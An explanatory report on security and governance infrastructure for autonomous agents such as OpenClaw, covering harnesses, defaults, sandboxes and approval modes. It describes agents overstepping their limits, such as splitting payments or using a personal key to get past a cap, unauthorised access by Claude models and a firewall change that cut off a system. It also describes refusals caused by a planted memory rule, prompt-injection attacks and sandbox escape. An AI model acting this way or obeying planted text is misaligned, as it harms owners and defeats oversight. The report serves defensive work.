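# Infrastructure for safe autonomous AI agents: what a security and governance stack would need

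## What is an autonomous AI agent, and how does it go wrong?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. It works in a loop, unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or the agent needs something from a person. People use agents to write code, answer customers, sort mail and file expenses. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

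An agent that can send payments may send a wrong one. Whether it does depends partly on the model and partly on the infrastructure around it: the access it starts with, the add-ons it loads, the notes it keeps, the people who can give it orders and the means of stopping it. This infrastructure consists of software, institutions, rules and users' knowledge.

### The parts of an agent

On its own, the model can only read and produce text. It acts on the world through the harness, the software around it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness broadly, as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself. Tools are the operations the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Skills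 are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. Memory is information an agent stores and reloads in later sessions. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make a mail server or a bank accept the agent's requests.

Anthropic divides an agent into layers slightly differently, counting the tools and the environment separately from the harness. Its main point, which holds under either division, is that most policy discussion centres on the model even though an agent's behaviour depends on all the layers together.

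OpenClaw is a convenient example of those layers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as free, open-source software, and it took its present name two months later. It runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and relies on an outside model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, for its reasoning. By early March 2026 it had about 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. That month, China restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) was less restrictive, and its *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains how to experiment with the software carefully.

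OpenClaw is worth studying partly because it is popular, but also because its code and documentation are public and it resembles many other agents. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, list thirty comparable projects and treat OpenClaw as representative of the class. They argue that four properties of these agents are each manageable alone but dangerous when combined in one loop: the agents take in untrusted content, carry on with tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and run with access to files, credentials and the operating system.

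### One request, from message to payment

For example, a shop owner might run an agent of this kind on her back-office computer, with access to her email, her files, a command line and the shop's payment account. Processing supplier invoices takes up her Friday afternoons, so she asks the agent to install a skill for it. The agent downloads one from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry where people publish and install skills, and saves it in its workspace, the folder it works from. OpenClaw loads the new skill at the next session. On Friday she messages the agent from her phone, asking it to pay the invoices that came in that week.

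OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides what follows into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. At intake, the message reaches the Gateway, the OpenClaw process that runs continuously on her computer. The Gateway checks that the sender is allowed to give it orders, matches the message to a session, and queues it so that two runs in the same session cannot interfere with each other.

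Next the harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will see. OpenClaw keeps several plain files for this in the workspace, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions and memory, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, and USER.md for facts about the owner. The harness combines these with its base prompt, material on the available skills, the conversation so far and the new message, then sends everything to the model. If an outside provider runs the model, this text leaves the owner's computer. IMDA notes that it may include files and emails she does not realise she is sharing.

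The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search of the mailbox for invoices since Monday. The harness checks the request against the tool's specification, runs the tool if policy allows, and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again. In the shop this might happen twenty times, as the agent finds the emails, opens the attachments, reads the skill's instructions, runs its script to extract amounts and account numbers, and calls the payment service. The model only requests the payment, and the harness or a program it starts carries it out with the stored credential. An outside safeguard can act between a request and its execution, and OpenClaw lets a plug-in inspect each tool call at that point and block it. The loop can run unattended for a long time, since the default limit is 48 hours for each model attempt.

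At the end, the harness sends a reply to her phone and keeps the transcript on disk. Anything the agent saved to memory can return to the context next Friday.

The most important feature of this sequence is that the owner's instruction, the skill author's instructions and every supplier's email are all in a single stretch of text by the time the model produces a payment request.

### Four sources of harm

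The shop's money could end up in the wrong hands in several quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent another.

An attacker may have added a line to one of the week's invoices, in white type on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. The owner cannot see the line, but the model processes it along with everything else, and the agent pays the attacker. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in something an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Restricting who may message the agent does not help, because the agent came across the text while carrying out the owner's own request.

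The weakness arises because language models don't separate commands from data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, a similar-looking flaw in databases, an attacker types a command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes what a visitor typed. A language model can't be fixed this way because it predicts the next token, roughly a word fragment, from all the text so far. Developers can label untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither is guaranteed to stop them.

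Security engineers have an older name for the general pattern, the "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs into machine code) could write to the system's billing file because it recorded what each customer used. Customers could not write to that file, but they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. In the attack described in UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a customer names the billing file. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

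A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The thief in the invoice case has no access to the shop's payment account and doesn't need it. Hardy's solution was a design called capabilities, in which each request carries its own permission, so a customer could give the compiler only access the customer already had. David C doubts that there is an equivalent fix for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and argues for limiting what a confused model can do.

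He endorses a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Strictly applied, the rule would stop the shop's agent from paying anyone while a supplier's email is in its context, even though its job is to make payments from those emails. One workaround is to split the work. OpenClaw's security documentation recommends a separate reader agent, without tools, that summarises untrusted content for the main agent. But the summary can still contain a false account number, so something other than the model has to compare that number with a list of known suppliers.

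Now suppose the invoices are genuine but the skill is malicious. Its instructions call for a setup script that copies the payment key to a stranger's server. *ClawdPwned*, a 2026 conference paper on the OpenClaw skills repository, describes how a published skill could harvest credit card numbers, steal cryptocurrency credentials or run disguised malware. Attackers have already put malicious skills on ClawHub. A careless author might also cause harm by accident, for example with a script that saves every invoice to a publicly readable folder. In either case the owner installed the skill, and once the script is running, the model's resistance to planted text makes no difference. Li and colleagues describe the general problem as one of trust, because each extension brings new code, prompts and permissions inside the boundary the owner relies on.

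A third possibility is that the owner makes a mistake in granting access to her agent, with no attack on the software. Suppose she adds it to the staff group chat so that employees can ask about deliveries. A part-time assistant asks it to refund a "customer" who is really his cousin, and it does. OpenClaw's developers think that in most failures, someone simply messages the bot and it complies. Everyone who may message an agent can direct it to use the same permissions. Those permissions can be very wide because, according to IMDA, an OpenClaw agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it. Letting strangers reach an installation over the internet is the same mistake on a larger scale.

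The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For the invoices, the agent might be allowed to read mail but not delete it, to open one folder instead of the whole disk, and to prepare payments for the owner to release. IMDA also advises using several agents with narrow jobs instead of a single all-powerful one. Least privilege limits the damage from prompt injection and bad skills, though it does not prevent either.

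An agent can also do something its owner never asked for when nobody attacks it, the skill is sound and the access is sensible. Suppose an invoice exceeds the daily payment limit. To get the week's invoices paid, the agent might split the sum into smaller payments, or find the key to its owner's personal account in an old file and pay from that. Li and colleagues use "harmful misoperation" for a related failure, in which an agent turns a vague request into an irreversible action the user did not intend, such as deleting the wrong files. IMDA also mentions unintended actions that come from creative problem-solving, which is closer to the payment example. In a mild real incident in February 2026, a computer science student who had let his OpenClaw agent explore platforms for agents discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. More serious cases have involved AI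 developers' own models, including four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other parties' systems.

One of these failures can lead to another. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes how planted text can enter through the context, trigger a tool action, persist in stored state and then spread to outside systems. If the shop's agent saves the false bank details as a note about the supplier, next month's payment also goes to the wrong account, even if the original email is gone by then.

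### Why good models and outside limits are both necessary

Better models have made prompt injection much harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded more than 8,000 times against 13 models in 41 scenarios. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* puts the number of attempts at 272,000, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date.

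These figures may understate the risk. The organisers counted an attack as successful only when the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rates exclude harmful actions that the agent did not hide. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, which is not quite true, 200 attempts with a 0.5% success rate each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once human attackers adapt to them.

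Some limits have to sit outside the model, because even perfect resistance to planted text would leave much of the problem in place. A skill's script can steal a key however well the model behaves, and a model cannot work out that the part-time assistant has no authority over refunds if nobody has told it who does. OpenClaw's documentation describes instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance" and assigns hard enforcement to tool policies, approvals, lists of permitted senders, and sandboxes, which are enclosed environments that limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its maintainers in effect expect models to be manipulated, and they usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past one of those boundaries. IMDA adds that kill switches, limits on outgoing connections and logging belong where the agent cannot change them.

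The model's own conduct still matters when outside limits are in place, because those limits check permissions and are poor at judging purposes. A rule can restrict payments to known suppliers and cap each one at $2,000, but it cannot easily verify that the goods on a $1,900 invoice from a known supplier arrived. Access sufficient to do a job is generally sufficient to do it badly, and an owner who tightens the rules until no bad payment is possible will also block every legitimate one.

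The limits placed on an agent are also software and can have flaws. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 a public tracking service listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical. An agent that looks for ways around its restrictions will sometimes find one, so a model that does not look for them is very valuable. Human approval is also imperfect, because users sometimes ignore repeated requests, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company trains Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous, which takes judgement that a sandbox cannot provide. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often.

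OpenClaw's developers have changed their security advice as models have improved. In May 2026 they put identity first, scope next and "model last", on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate any model. By September they were calling the choice of model the first and cheapest layer of defence, while keeping hard enforcement wherever the owner could not accept the worst outcome. For the shop, that means using the strongest model available to handle the suppliers' mail, but not letting it send money to an account the owner has never paid before.

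## What parts have been proposed for a safety stack?

The payment limit on the shop's agent is one safeguard on one computer. Since 2025, researchers have proposed longer lists of what safe agents would need, and the lists overlap less than one might expect. Security engineers mostly write about the owner's machine and what the agent loads, reads, remembers and runs there, while governance researchers mostly write about the agent's dealings with everyone else, including the supplier who wants to know whose software emailed him.

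### Infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an early and detailed list of parts for governing agents. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with and affect the world. It compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on every driver, whereas a training course changes only the driver who takes it.

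Chan's short talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure* presents such infrastructure as a backup for when training fails. Training may not carry over to situations developers never foresaw, and competition may lead companies to release agents too early. But an agent can scam someone only by acting in the world, so it has no effect if everyone refuses to deal with it.

Chan and colleagues sort nine research directions under three functions. Three concern attribution, connecting actions and other information to a particular agent, user or company. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. Certification covers making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can include its identity binding and certifications.

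Four proposals are meant to shape how agents interact. An agent channel separates agents' traffic to a service from other traffic, so the service could block agents during an incident and keep serving people. An oversight layer detects when someone should intervene and lets them do so. Communication protocols let agents exchange messages, and commitment devices, such as escrow, hold agents to their agreements.

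The remaining function is to detect and remedy harm. Incident reporting collects accounts of what went wrong, including from other agents that witnessed it, and rollbacks void or undo an agent's actions. If the shop's agent tried to pay a thief, an oversight layer might hold the payment. If the payment went through anyway, a rollback might recover the money, and other shops might learn about the thief from an incident report.

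The internet is the model for these proposals. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and confirms the site's identity. This made it reasonably safe to type a card number into a web page, and a huge retail market came to depend on it. Browsers also warn people about sites that lack HTTPS. Chan and colleagues imagine a certification system that would similarly warn people and other agents when an agent lacks certain safeguards.

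The analogy works better for adoption than for the content of the certificates. A website's certificate establishes who controls a domain, which a computer can check, but an agent's certificate might have to describe how the agent will behave. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to verify that. They also cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks, as an example of internet infrastructure that went wrong. It lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because it is hard to replace a protocol that everybody uses.

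Some of the nine directions need far more cooperation than others. An agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it, whereas an oversight layer helps even the first owner to install one. Chan and colleagues don't say which to build first, but this difference is a good reason for anyone with little money or influence to start with oversight and rollbacks.

Later governance work has mostly added similar parts to the list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds contractual standards of conduct, named arbitrators, cancellation periods for expensive commitments, and reputation records that other parties can consult. Reputation records depend on attribution, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the three functions and describes agent identity as becoming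 a standard feature of cloud platforms.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published their proposals in August, after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Their list covers agent IDs, recurring reports on how deployed models behave, possible legal personhood for agents, and payments. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the two lists are not independent.

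On payments, they worry that an agent could accumulate money faster than regulators can follow, either on a criminal's orders or, in the future, of its own accord. They suggest restricting which transactions agents can make and creating procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. However, strict limits could push such an agent into cryptocurrency, where it would need no proof of identity and nobody could reverse its transfers. So they also suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human has explicitly asked for them.

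### Security on the owner's machine

The security lists start from the loop inside the agent. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, divide an agent's operation into five stages and propose a layer of defence for each:

| Stage | What the agent does | Main defences proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Loads settings and skills | Vetting, cryptographic signatures, rejection of settings that grant too much access |
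| Input | Takes in messages and outside content | A small separate model that flags data containing orders |
| Inference | Reasons and uses memory | A filter on new memories, saved snapshots, checks for drift from the original goal |
| Decision | Chooses tools and makes a plan | A second model that compares the plan with the user's request |
| Execution | Acts on files, programs and networks | Confinement by the operating system, monitoring, human approval of irreversible actions |

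Following the stages in order helps show why one good defence is not enough. A sandbox at the execution stage can't repair memory that an attacker corrupted earlier, and a filter on incoming text does little if the agent loaded a malicious skill at start-up.

Deng and colleagues therefore argue for defence in depth, in which an attack has to get past several different safeguards. But in their coverage chart, ten of the fifteen threats are covered by a single layer each, out of five, so the design as drawn has many single points of failure. Prompt injection, for example, is covered only by the input layer. The chart probably understates the overlap, since it omits some protections, such as a tight sandbox limiting what a malicious skill could reach.

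In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li and colleagues organise their remedies by four engineering principles: least privilege, runtime isolation, extension governance and auditability. Isolation includes keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's context by default. Extension governance means checking who published a skill, which permissions it declares and whether anyone has revoked it before it inherits the agent's authority. Auditability means keeping records that let an investigator tell a prompt injection from a bad skill or a misunderstanding. Deng and colleagues include monitoring at the execution stage but no separate layer for record-keeping, so the two schemes work best together.

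A third scheme is closer to the governance lists. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) sort threats into cognition, execution and interaction, and the interaction layer includes stolen credentials and forged messages between agents. Even there, they mainly want to protect the agent's owner. Chan and colleagues give much more attention to strangers whom the agent might harm.

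### Which proposals come with tests

Most of these works argue for their proposals without testing them. Chan and colleagues discuss uses, limitations and open questions for each direction but report no experiments. Hadfield and colleagues report ideas from a workshop. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to have completed empirical validation.

*Taming OpenClaw* is a partial exception, because Deng and colleagues did demonstrate the attacks. In one, they planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. In another case, with no attacker involved, a request for a basic security check led the agent to change the firewall and stop services until the system was unreachable. These demonstrations are good evidence that the problems are real, but little evidence of whether the five layers work, because Deng and colleagues did not measure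 the layers' effect in the same way.

Two other groups did compare OpenClaw with and without added defences. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested each attack scenario in two modes. In one, the agent had only its model and basic permission system. The other added a layer that classified risks and required human approval for any operation of medium risk or above. The paper scored each mode by the percentage of scenarios blocked. An agent that refused to do anything would score 100%, so the score has to be read alongside a measure of useful work.

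*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) measured how a different set of defences affected legitimate work. Agents under attack completed an average of 93% of legitimate tasks without unjustified blocking before the researchers added their defences, and slightly fewer afterwards. That is a small drop, if it holds up outside the laboratory. The result does not show whether an owner who receives dozens of approval requests a day would keep reading them.

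Governance proposals are harder to test than technical ones. One team can install a sandbox and attack it, but a reputation system doesn't work until many parties use it. The lack of experiments is therefore weaker evidence against agent IDs than against a proposed memory filter, which somebody could test quickly.

### Defaults, skills, memory and users

Four things concern the ordinary owner most directly: the settings an agent starts with, the skills it loads, the memory it keeps and what its user knows. The proposals cover them very unevenly. The comparison also includes two guidance documents, IMDA's case study on OpenClaw and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

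| Proposal | Default settings | Skills | Memory | User education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Not treated | Not treated | Excluded by definition | Not treated |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Not treated | Not treated | Not treated | Not treated |
| Deng and colleagues | Checks on settings at start-up | Vetting and signatures | Filters and snapshots | Not treated |
| Li and colleagues | Named as a risk | Checks on publisher and permissions | Named as a risk | Not treated |
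| Frontier Model Forum | Access limits, but little on defaults | Directories of vetted tools | Named as a risk | Briefly |
| IMDA | Advice to tighten them | Advice to use trusted skills only | Named as a risk, with advice on restoring a clean state | Staff training and guidance |

Chan and colleagues leave out memory because they count it as part of an agent's basic operation. That definition of infrastructure is reasonable, but an agent with a valid ID and certificate can still act on a false account number stored in its memory. The omission matters in practice. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, and 64% to 74% of the time once attackers had compromised the agent's stored capabilities, identity or knowledge.

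User education is the most neglected of the four. Only IMDA gives it a heading, and its one recommendation there is addressed to employers, so it doesn't cover people who install OpenClaw at home.

### Who should carry the burden

There is also no agreement on who should do the work. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (Security Boulevard, 2026) describes how its author reported flaws in several AI tools and was almost always told that anything outside the model itself, including prompt injection, was out of scope. The author's company does security research, so it has an interest in the complaint. But OpenClaw's maintainers also close most reports of prompt injection. A shop owner who lost money to prompt injection could find that neither the model's developer nor the harness's maintainers considered the flaw theirs.

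The best reason to put the burden on the model developer is that better training protects the users of every harness the model runs in. There may be dozens of these, some of them weekend projects with hardly any controls. But buyers have trouble telling how well a developer has done. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare agent systems on resistance to prompt injection, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods.

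United Nations University makes the strongest case for focusing on the harness. A test of the model alone can't detect a memory that someone poisoned two sessions earlier. The harness also lets small errors add up. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, an agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Only the harness can impose the checkpoints and step limits that can stop such a chain of errors. But many harnesses are free software whose makers have no contract with anyone. Users can also remove the makers' safeguards. According to Deng and colleagues, OpenClaw's users can switch off both the sandbox and signature checks on plug-ins.

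The registry is the natural place to check skills because it can examine each one once for everyone who will install it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) calls for mandatory security review by marketplace operators. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) compares skills to browser extensions, which got stricter controls only after significant incidents. Review has limits because a skill's author can add malicious code in a later update and, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

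The shop owner knows things that nobody else in the chain does, such as which suppliers are real, which files would embarrass her and how much she can afford to lose. She also decides how much access to grant, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the potential damage grows with access. IMDA expects OpenClaw's users to add guardrails themselves, and wants them to accept risk deliberately instead of by overlooking settings. But its recommendations include sending all outbound connections through a policy-enforcing proxy and having an intermediary insert credentials into each request, which most shop owners, unlike a bank's IT department, can't manage.

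Chan and colleagues see a case for government involvement because they suspect that the market will supply too little oversight. AI companies may not want users to restrict activities that make money, such as purchases and advertising. Merchants may resist rollbacks, which make their sales less predictable. US law already lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, and governments could require something similar for agents' mistakes.

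The Frontier Model Forum proposes shared responsibility, with guidance for each party on the layers it controls. This is sensible, but when a duty is shared, it is easy for no one to take it on. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes incidents in which it is hard to identify the responsible party. A better rule would give each job to whoever can do it once for many people. Registries would check skills, harness makers would set safe defaults, developers would train models to resist planted text, and the state would step in where those parties have no reason to act. The owner would make only the decisions that depend on her own affairs, such as which suppliers to pay.

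### Four grades of readiness

Owners can switch on some of the proposed parts today, while others are only described in a paper. This section gives each safeguard one of four grades to show how available it is as of December 2026. Safeguards are graded separately because a product may include one and lack another.

A safeguard is "in general use" if most agents of the relevant kind run with it and their owners did not have to turn it on. The evidence must be a default setting in widely used software or a count of real installations, not just a company's announcement.

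"Available but optional" means that an owner can have the safeguard now but must choose, buy or configure it. A working release with public documentation is enough evidence. OpenClaw's sandbox met this standard in May 2026, when IMDA reported that the agent could read files anywhere on the computer unless the sandbox was on. Another example is Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities and access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists it among the services available in November.

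A part is graded "specified or prototyped" if it has a published design detailed enough for another team to build, or a working research version tested in a reported experiment. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, which specifies "agent cards" that describe an agent to others. The specification alone would be enough for agent cards to get this grade, and products that support it would raise the grade.

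Anything short of that is graded "missing", including a safeguard that somebody has named and recommended but not designed. It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, so this grade requires a dated finding from someone who looked, and a later discovery can change the grade. For example, *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

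None of the grades measures whether a safeguard works. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, would have been graded as available for years. Yet Chan and colleagues cite research showing that it often did no checks, and that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

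## What should an agent be able to do by default?

A default setting applies when an agent's owner has not chosen another. The six defaults that matter most on the first run determine who may message the agent, which computers can connect to it, which files it can read, whether its commands run in a sandbox, which outside addresses it may contact, and which actions need a person's approval. A shop owner who installs OpenClaw to save time may not know that any of these settings exist.

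OpenClaw's defaults are fairly strict about who can reach the agent but loose about what it may do after that, so its documentation can seem contradictory. *Security* (August 2026) says the software ships with conservative defaults, while *The trust boundary* (September) says sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the owner's computer without prompts. Both are accurate, because the August page is mostly about keeping strangers out and the September page is about confining the agent.

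### Who can reach the agent

OpenClaw uses pairing for private messages by default. When an unknown person writes to the agent, the software replies with a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. A longer version of OpenClaw's *Security* adds that codes expire after an hour and that each channel holds at most three pending requests. An owner can open the agent to everyone only by deliberately changing a setting. If the shop's owner did so, any stranger who found its WhatsApp number could give orders to an agent that can spend the shop's money.

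Group chats are harder to control. OpenClaw accepts messages only from listed groups, and usually only when someone mentions the agent by name. But this doesn't limit who in a listed group can give orders, and IMDA warned in May 2026 that an agent connected to a shared channel might take instructions from any participant. OpenClaw has a separate list of permitted senders within a group, which the owner could use to keep the part-time assistant from ordering refunds. On a few workplace chat services, anyone in the workspace can give the agent orders by default.

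Text from people the owner hasn't approved can still reach the model. If an approved employee replies to a stranger's message, OpenClaw by default passes the stranger's quoted words to the model too. Private messages from different people also go into one shared session unless someone separates them, and the agent may then repeat to one person what another told it. OpenClaw's setup program now separates them, but an owner who skips it still gets the shared session.

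The network setting controls which computers can connect to the Gateway. A program can listen on the loopback address, which only the same computer can use, or on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from every network the computer is attached to. With 0.0.0.0, anyone on the shop's Wi-Fi can try to connect, and so can anyone on the internet if the router forwards the connection. Anyone who gets in with the Gateway's shared password or token can do nearly anything, because that credential carries the owner's full powers.

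### Exposed installations and known flaws

Reports conflict on whether early versions of OpenClaw listened on every network. For ordinary computers, the project's own documents show the answer from January 2026 onwards, as the 25 January version of *Security* (2026) lists loopback as the default.

Containers are an exception. A container is a packaged environment with its own private network, and even the computer that hosts it cannot reach a program that listens only on the container's loopback address. The default address inside a container is therefore currently 0.0.0.0, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. If this was also the case in January, people who installed the software in different ways could have correctly reported opposite defaults. The January documents do not cover the first releases, in November and December 2025, so the default in those releases remains unclear.

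Optional authentication was a bigger weakness at the time. According to the 12 January version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the Gateway checked credentials only if the owner had set some. The setup program created a token automatically, but if the owner skipped it, any software on the computer could connect to the Gateway and change its configuration.

This is tolerable while only the same computer can connect to the Gateway. It becomes serious if the owner puts the Gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on. Those requests can appear to come from the same computer, so a Gateway that trusts local callers may also trust requests from anyone on the internet.

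The developers closed most of these gaps within months:

- From version 2026.1.24-3, OpenClaw's built-in security audit flagged a local control page without authentication as critical.
- By early 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI*, the software refused to listen beyond loopback without authentication.
- A test release of 31 March stopped one proxy configuration from treating callers on the same machine as logged in, as OpenClaw's release notes record.
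- The Gateway now refuses connections altogether if the owner has set up no valid way to log in, according to another version of OpenClaw's *Network exposure*.

The University of Hong Kong's security alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* reported more than 900 installations on the internet without authentication. The alert uses the software's earlier name, so it describes the situation around January 2026, before most of the changes above.

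A count of "exposed" Gateways might include every Gateway that answers from the internet, or only those that let a stranger in without a password. The first count will be larger, and many of the installations in it may have strong passwords. HKU's figure is the second kind, which is narrower and more worrying. We can't use it to work out how common the mistake was without knowing how many people were running the software, which GitHub stars don't show.

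Flaws in the software make exposure more dangerous. IMDA, using data from the tracking service OpenCVE, counted more than 400 vulnerabilities. More than 100 were rated "high", meaning they could lead to major damage such as data theft. The critical ones could let an attacker take over the whole system remotely without logging in.

These are running totals, so they overstate the number of flaws open on any one day. The developers had fixed many of them and published over 100 updates by 27 April. A high count also partly reflects how many people were looking. But IMDA found that new flaws were still appearing frequently, and an owner who doesn't install updates keeps the old ones. The loopback default helps even then, because an attacker generally can't use a remote flaw against a Gateway they can't connect to.

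### What the agent can do once it has an order

By default, an OpenClaw agent can access its owner's files, including the keys and session data that OpenClaw stores. The agent may also be able to use a web browser. If that browser is logged in to the owner's bank, the agent can act on the bank's website without seeing a password. The January documentation therefore recommended giving the agent a separate browser profile. IMDA goes further and advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data.

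OpenClaw can limit what an agent can do by running its commands in a sandbox, a container made with Docker or Podman. In the default profile, the container has no network connection, cannot change its own system files, and runs without administrator rights. In the January version, the container also had no access to the agent's ordinary workspace unless the owner allowed it. While the sandbox is active, OpenClaw rejects requests to run individual commands outside it.

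OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the owner turns it on. If she configures it but leaves the main switch off, ordinary commands run directly on her computer, and only commands that explicitly require a sandbox fail. The security audit checks for this mistake, which suggests that people make it. It also checks for a related mistake, where an owner removes the agent's file-editing tools but leaves the command line, which the agent can use to edit the same files.

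Even an active sandbox can fail to contain an agent. IMDA notes that containers share the core of the operating system with the host computer, and that a program can sometimes escape. It recommends also limiting outgoing connections and the agent's identity and access.

Egress control limits outgoing connections. It helps prevent theft because a malicious skill that reads the payment key usually still has to send it somewhere. A command that runs directly on the shop's computer can contact any address the computer can. The default sandbox allows no network access, which would stop the theft but also keep a script from reaching the payment service. Most useful jobs need something in between, such as a short list of permitted addresses.

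Network rules alone can't prevent every data leak, because the agent can also send chat messages. By default, an OpenClaw agent with access to the messaging tool can write to conversations other than the one its instructions came from, including those on other chat services. An agent fooled by a planted instruction could send a customer list over WhatsApp without contacting any forbidden address. OpenClaw has a setting that keeps messages within the current conversation, but the owner has to turn it on.

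### How commands stopped needing approval

The approval setting has moved in the opposite direction from the network settings. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a command could run on the owner's computer in January 2026 only if the general policy, a list of permitted commands and, where required, a person all allowed it. If the software needed approval and could not reach anyone, it refused to run the command.

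In April, OpenClaw version 2026.4.2 changed the default to what its release notes call "YOLO mode". Commands on the owner's computer no longer had to match a list of allowed commands, and the software no longer asked about them. This was still the default as of September.

Owners do have more choice than before. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out five modes:

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a command on the owner's computer |
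|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | It runs only if it is on the list, and OpenClaw asks nobody |
| Ask | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise OpenClaw asks a person |
| Auto | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise an automatic reviewer allows it once, refuses it or asks a person |
| Full (default) | It runs without the ordinary prompts |

Version 2026.8.1, released in August, also let users set each session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), existing sessions without such a setting kept their previous permissions. Someone who installed OpenClaw in May and kept it updated could therefore still have sessions with the permissions they had in May.

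OpenClaw's developers say the no-prompt default is intentional. They describe OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and on that view there is little reason to keep asking the operator to confirm her own instructions. There is also a practical argument against prompting, since the invoice job might take twenty tool calls and a person who has to approve all of them will probably stop reading them.

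The weakness in this reasoning is that an agent with a trusted operator can still receive untrusted input. Pairing prevents a thief from giving the shop's agent orders over WhatsApp, but he can still send it an invoice with instructions hidden in the text. The no-prompt default suits an agent that reads only its owner's files much better than one that reads mail from the public.

The security audit's automatic repairs restrict open group chats, tighten file permissions and restore redaction of secrets in logs, but she has to turn on the sandbox and approvals herself. The audit gives a broad warning about the no-prompt setting but doesn't treat it as proof of a bug.

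### What other agents allow

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw that starts the agent inside a sandbox with a written policy on files and outgoing connections, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). The basic list of permitted addresses includes NVIDIA's and Anthropic's model services, GitHub, ClawHub and the npm software registry.

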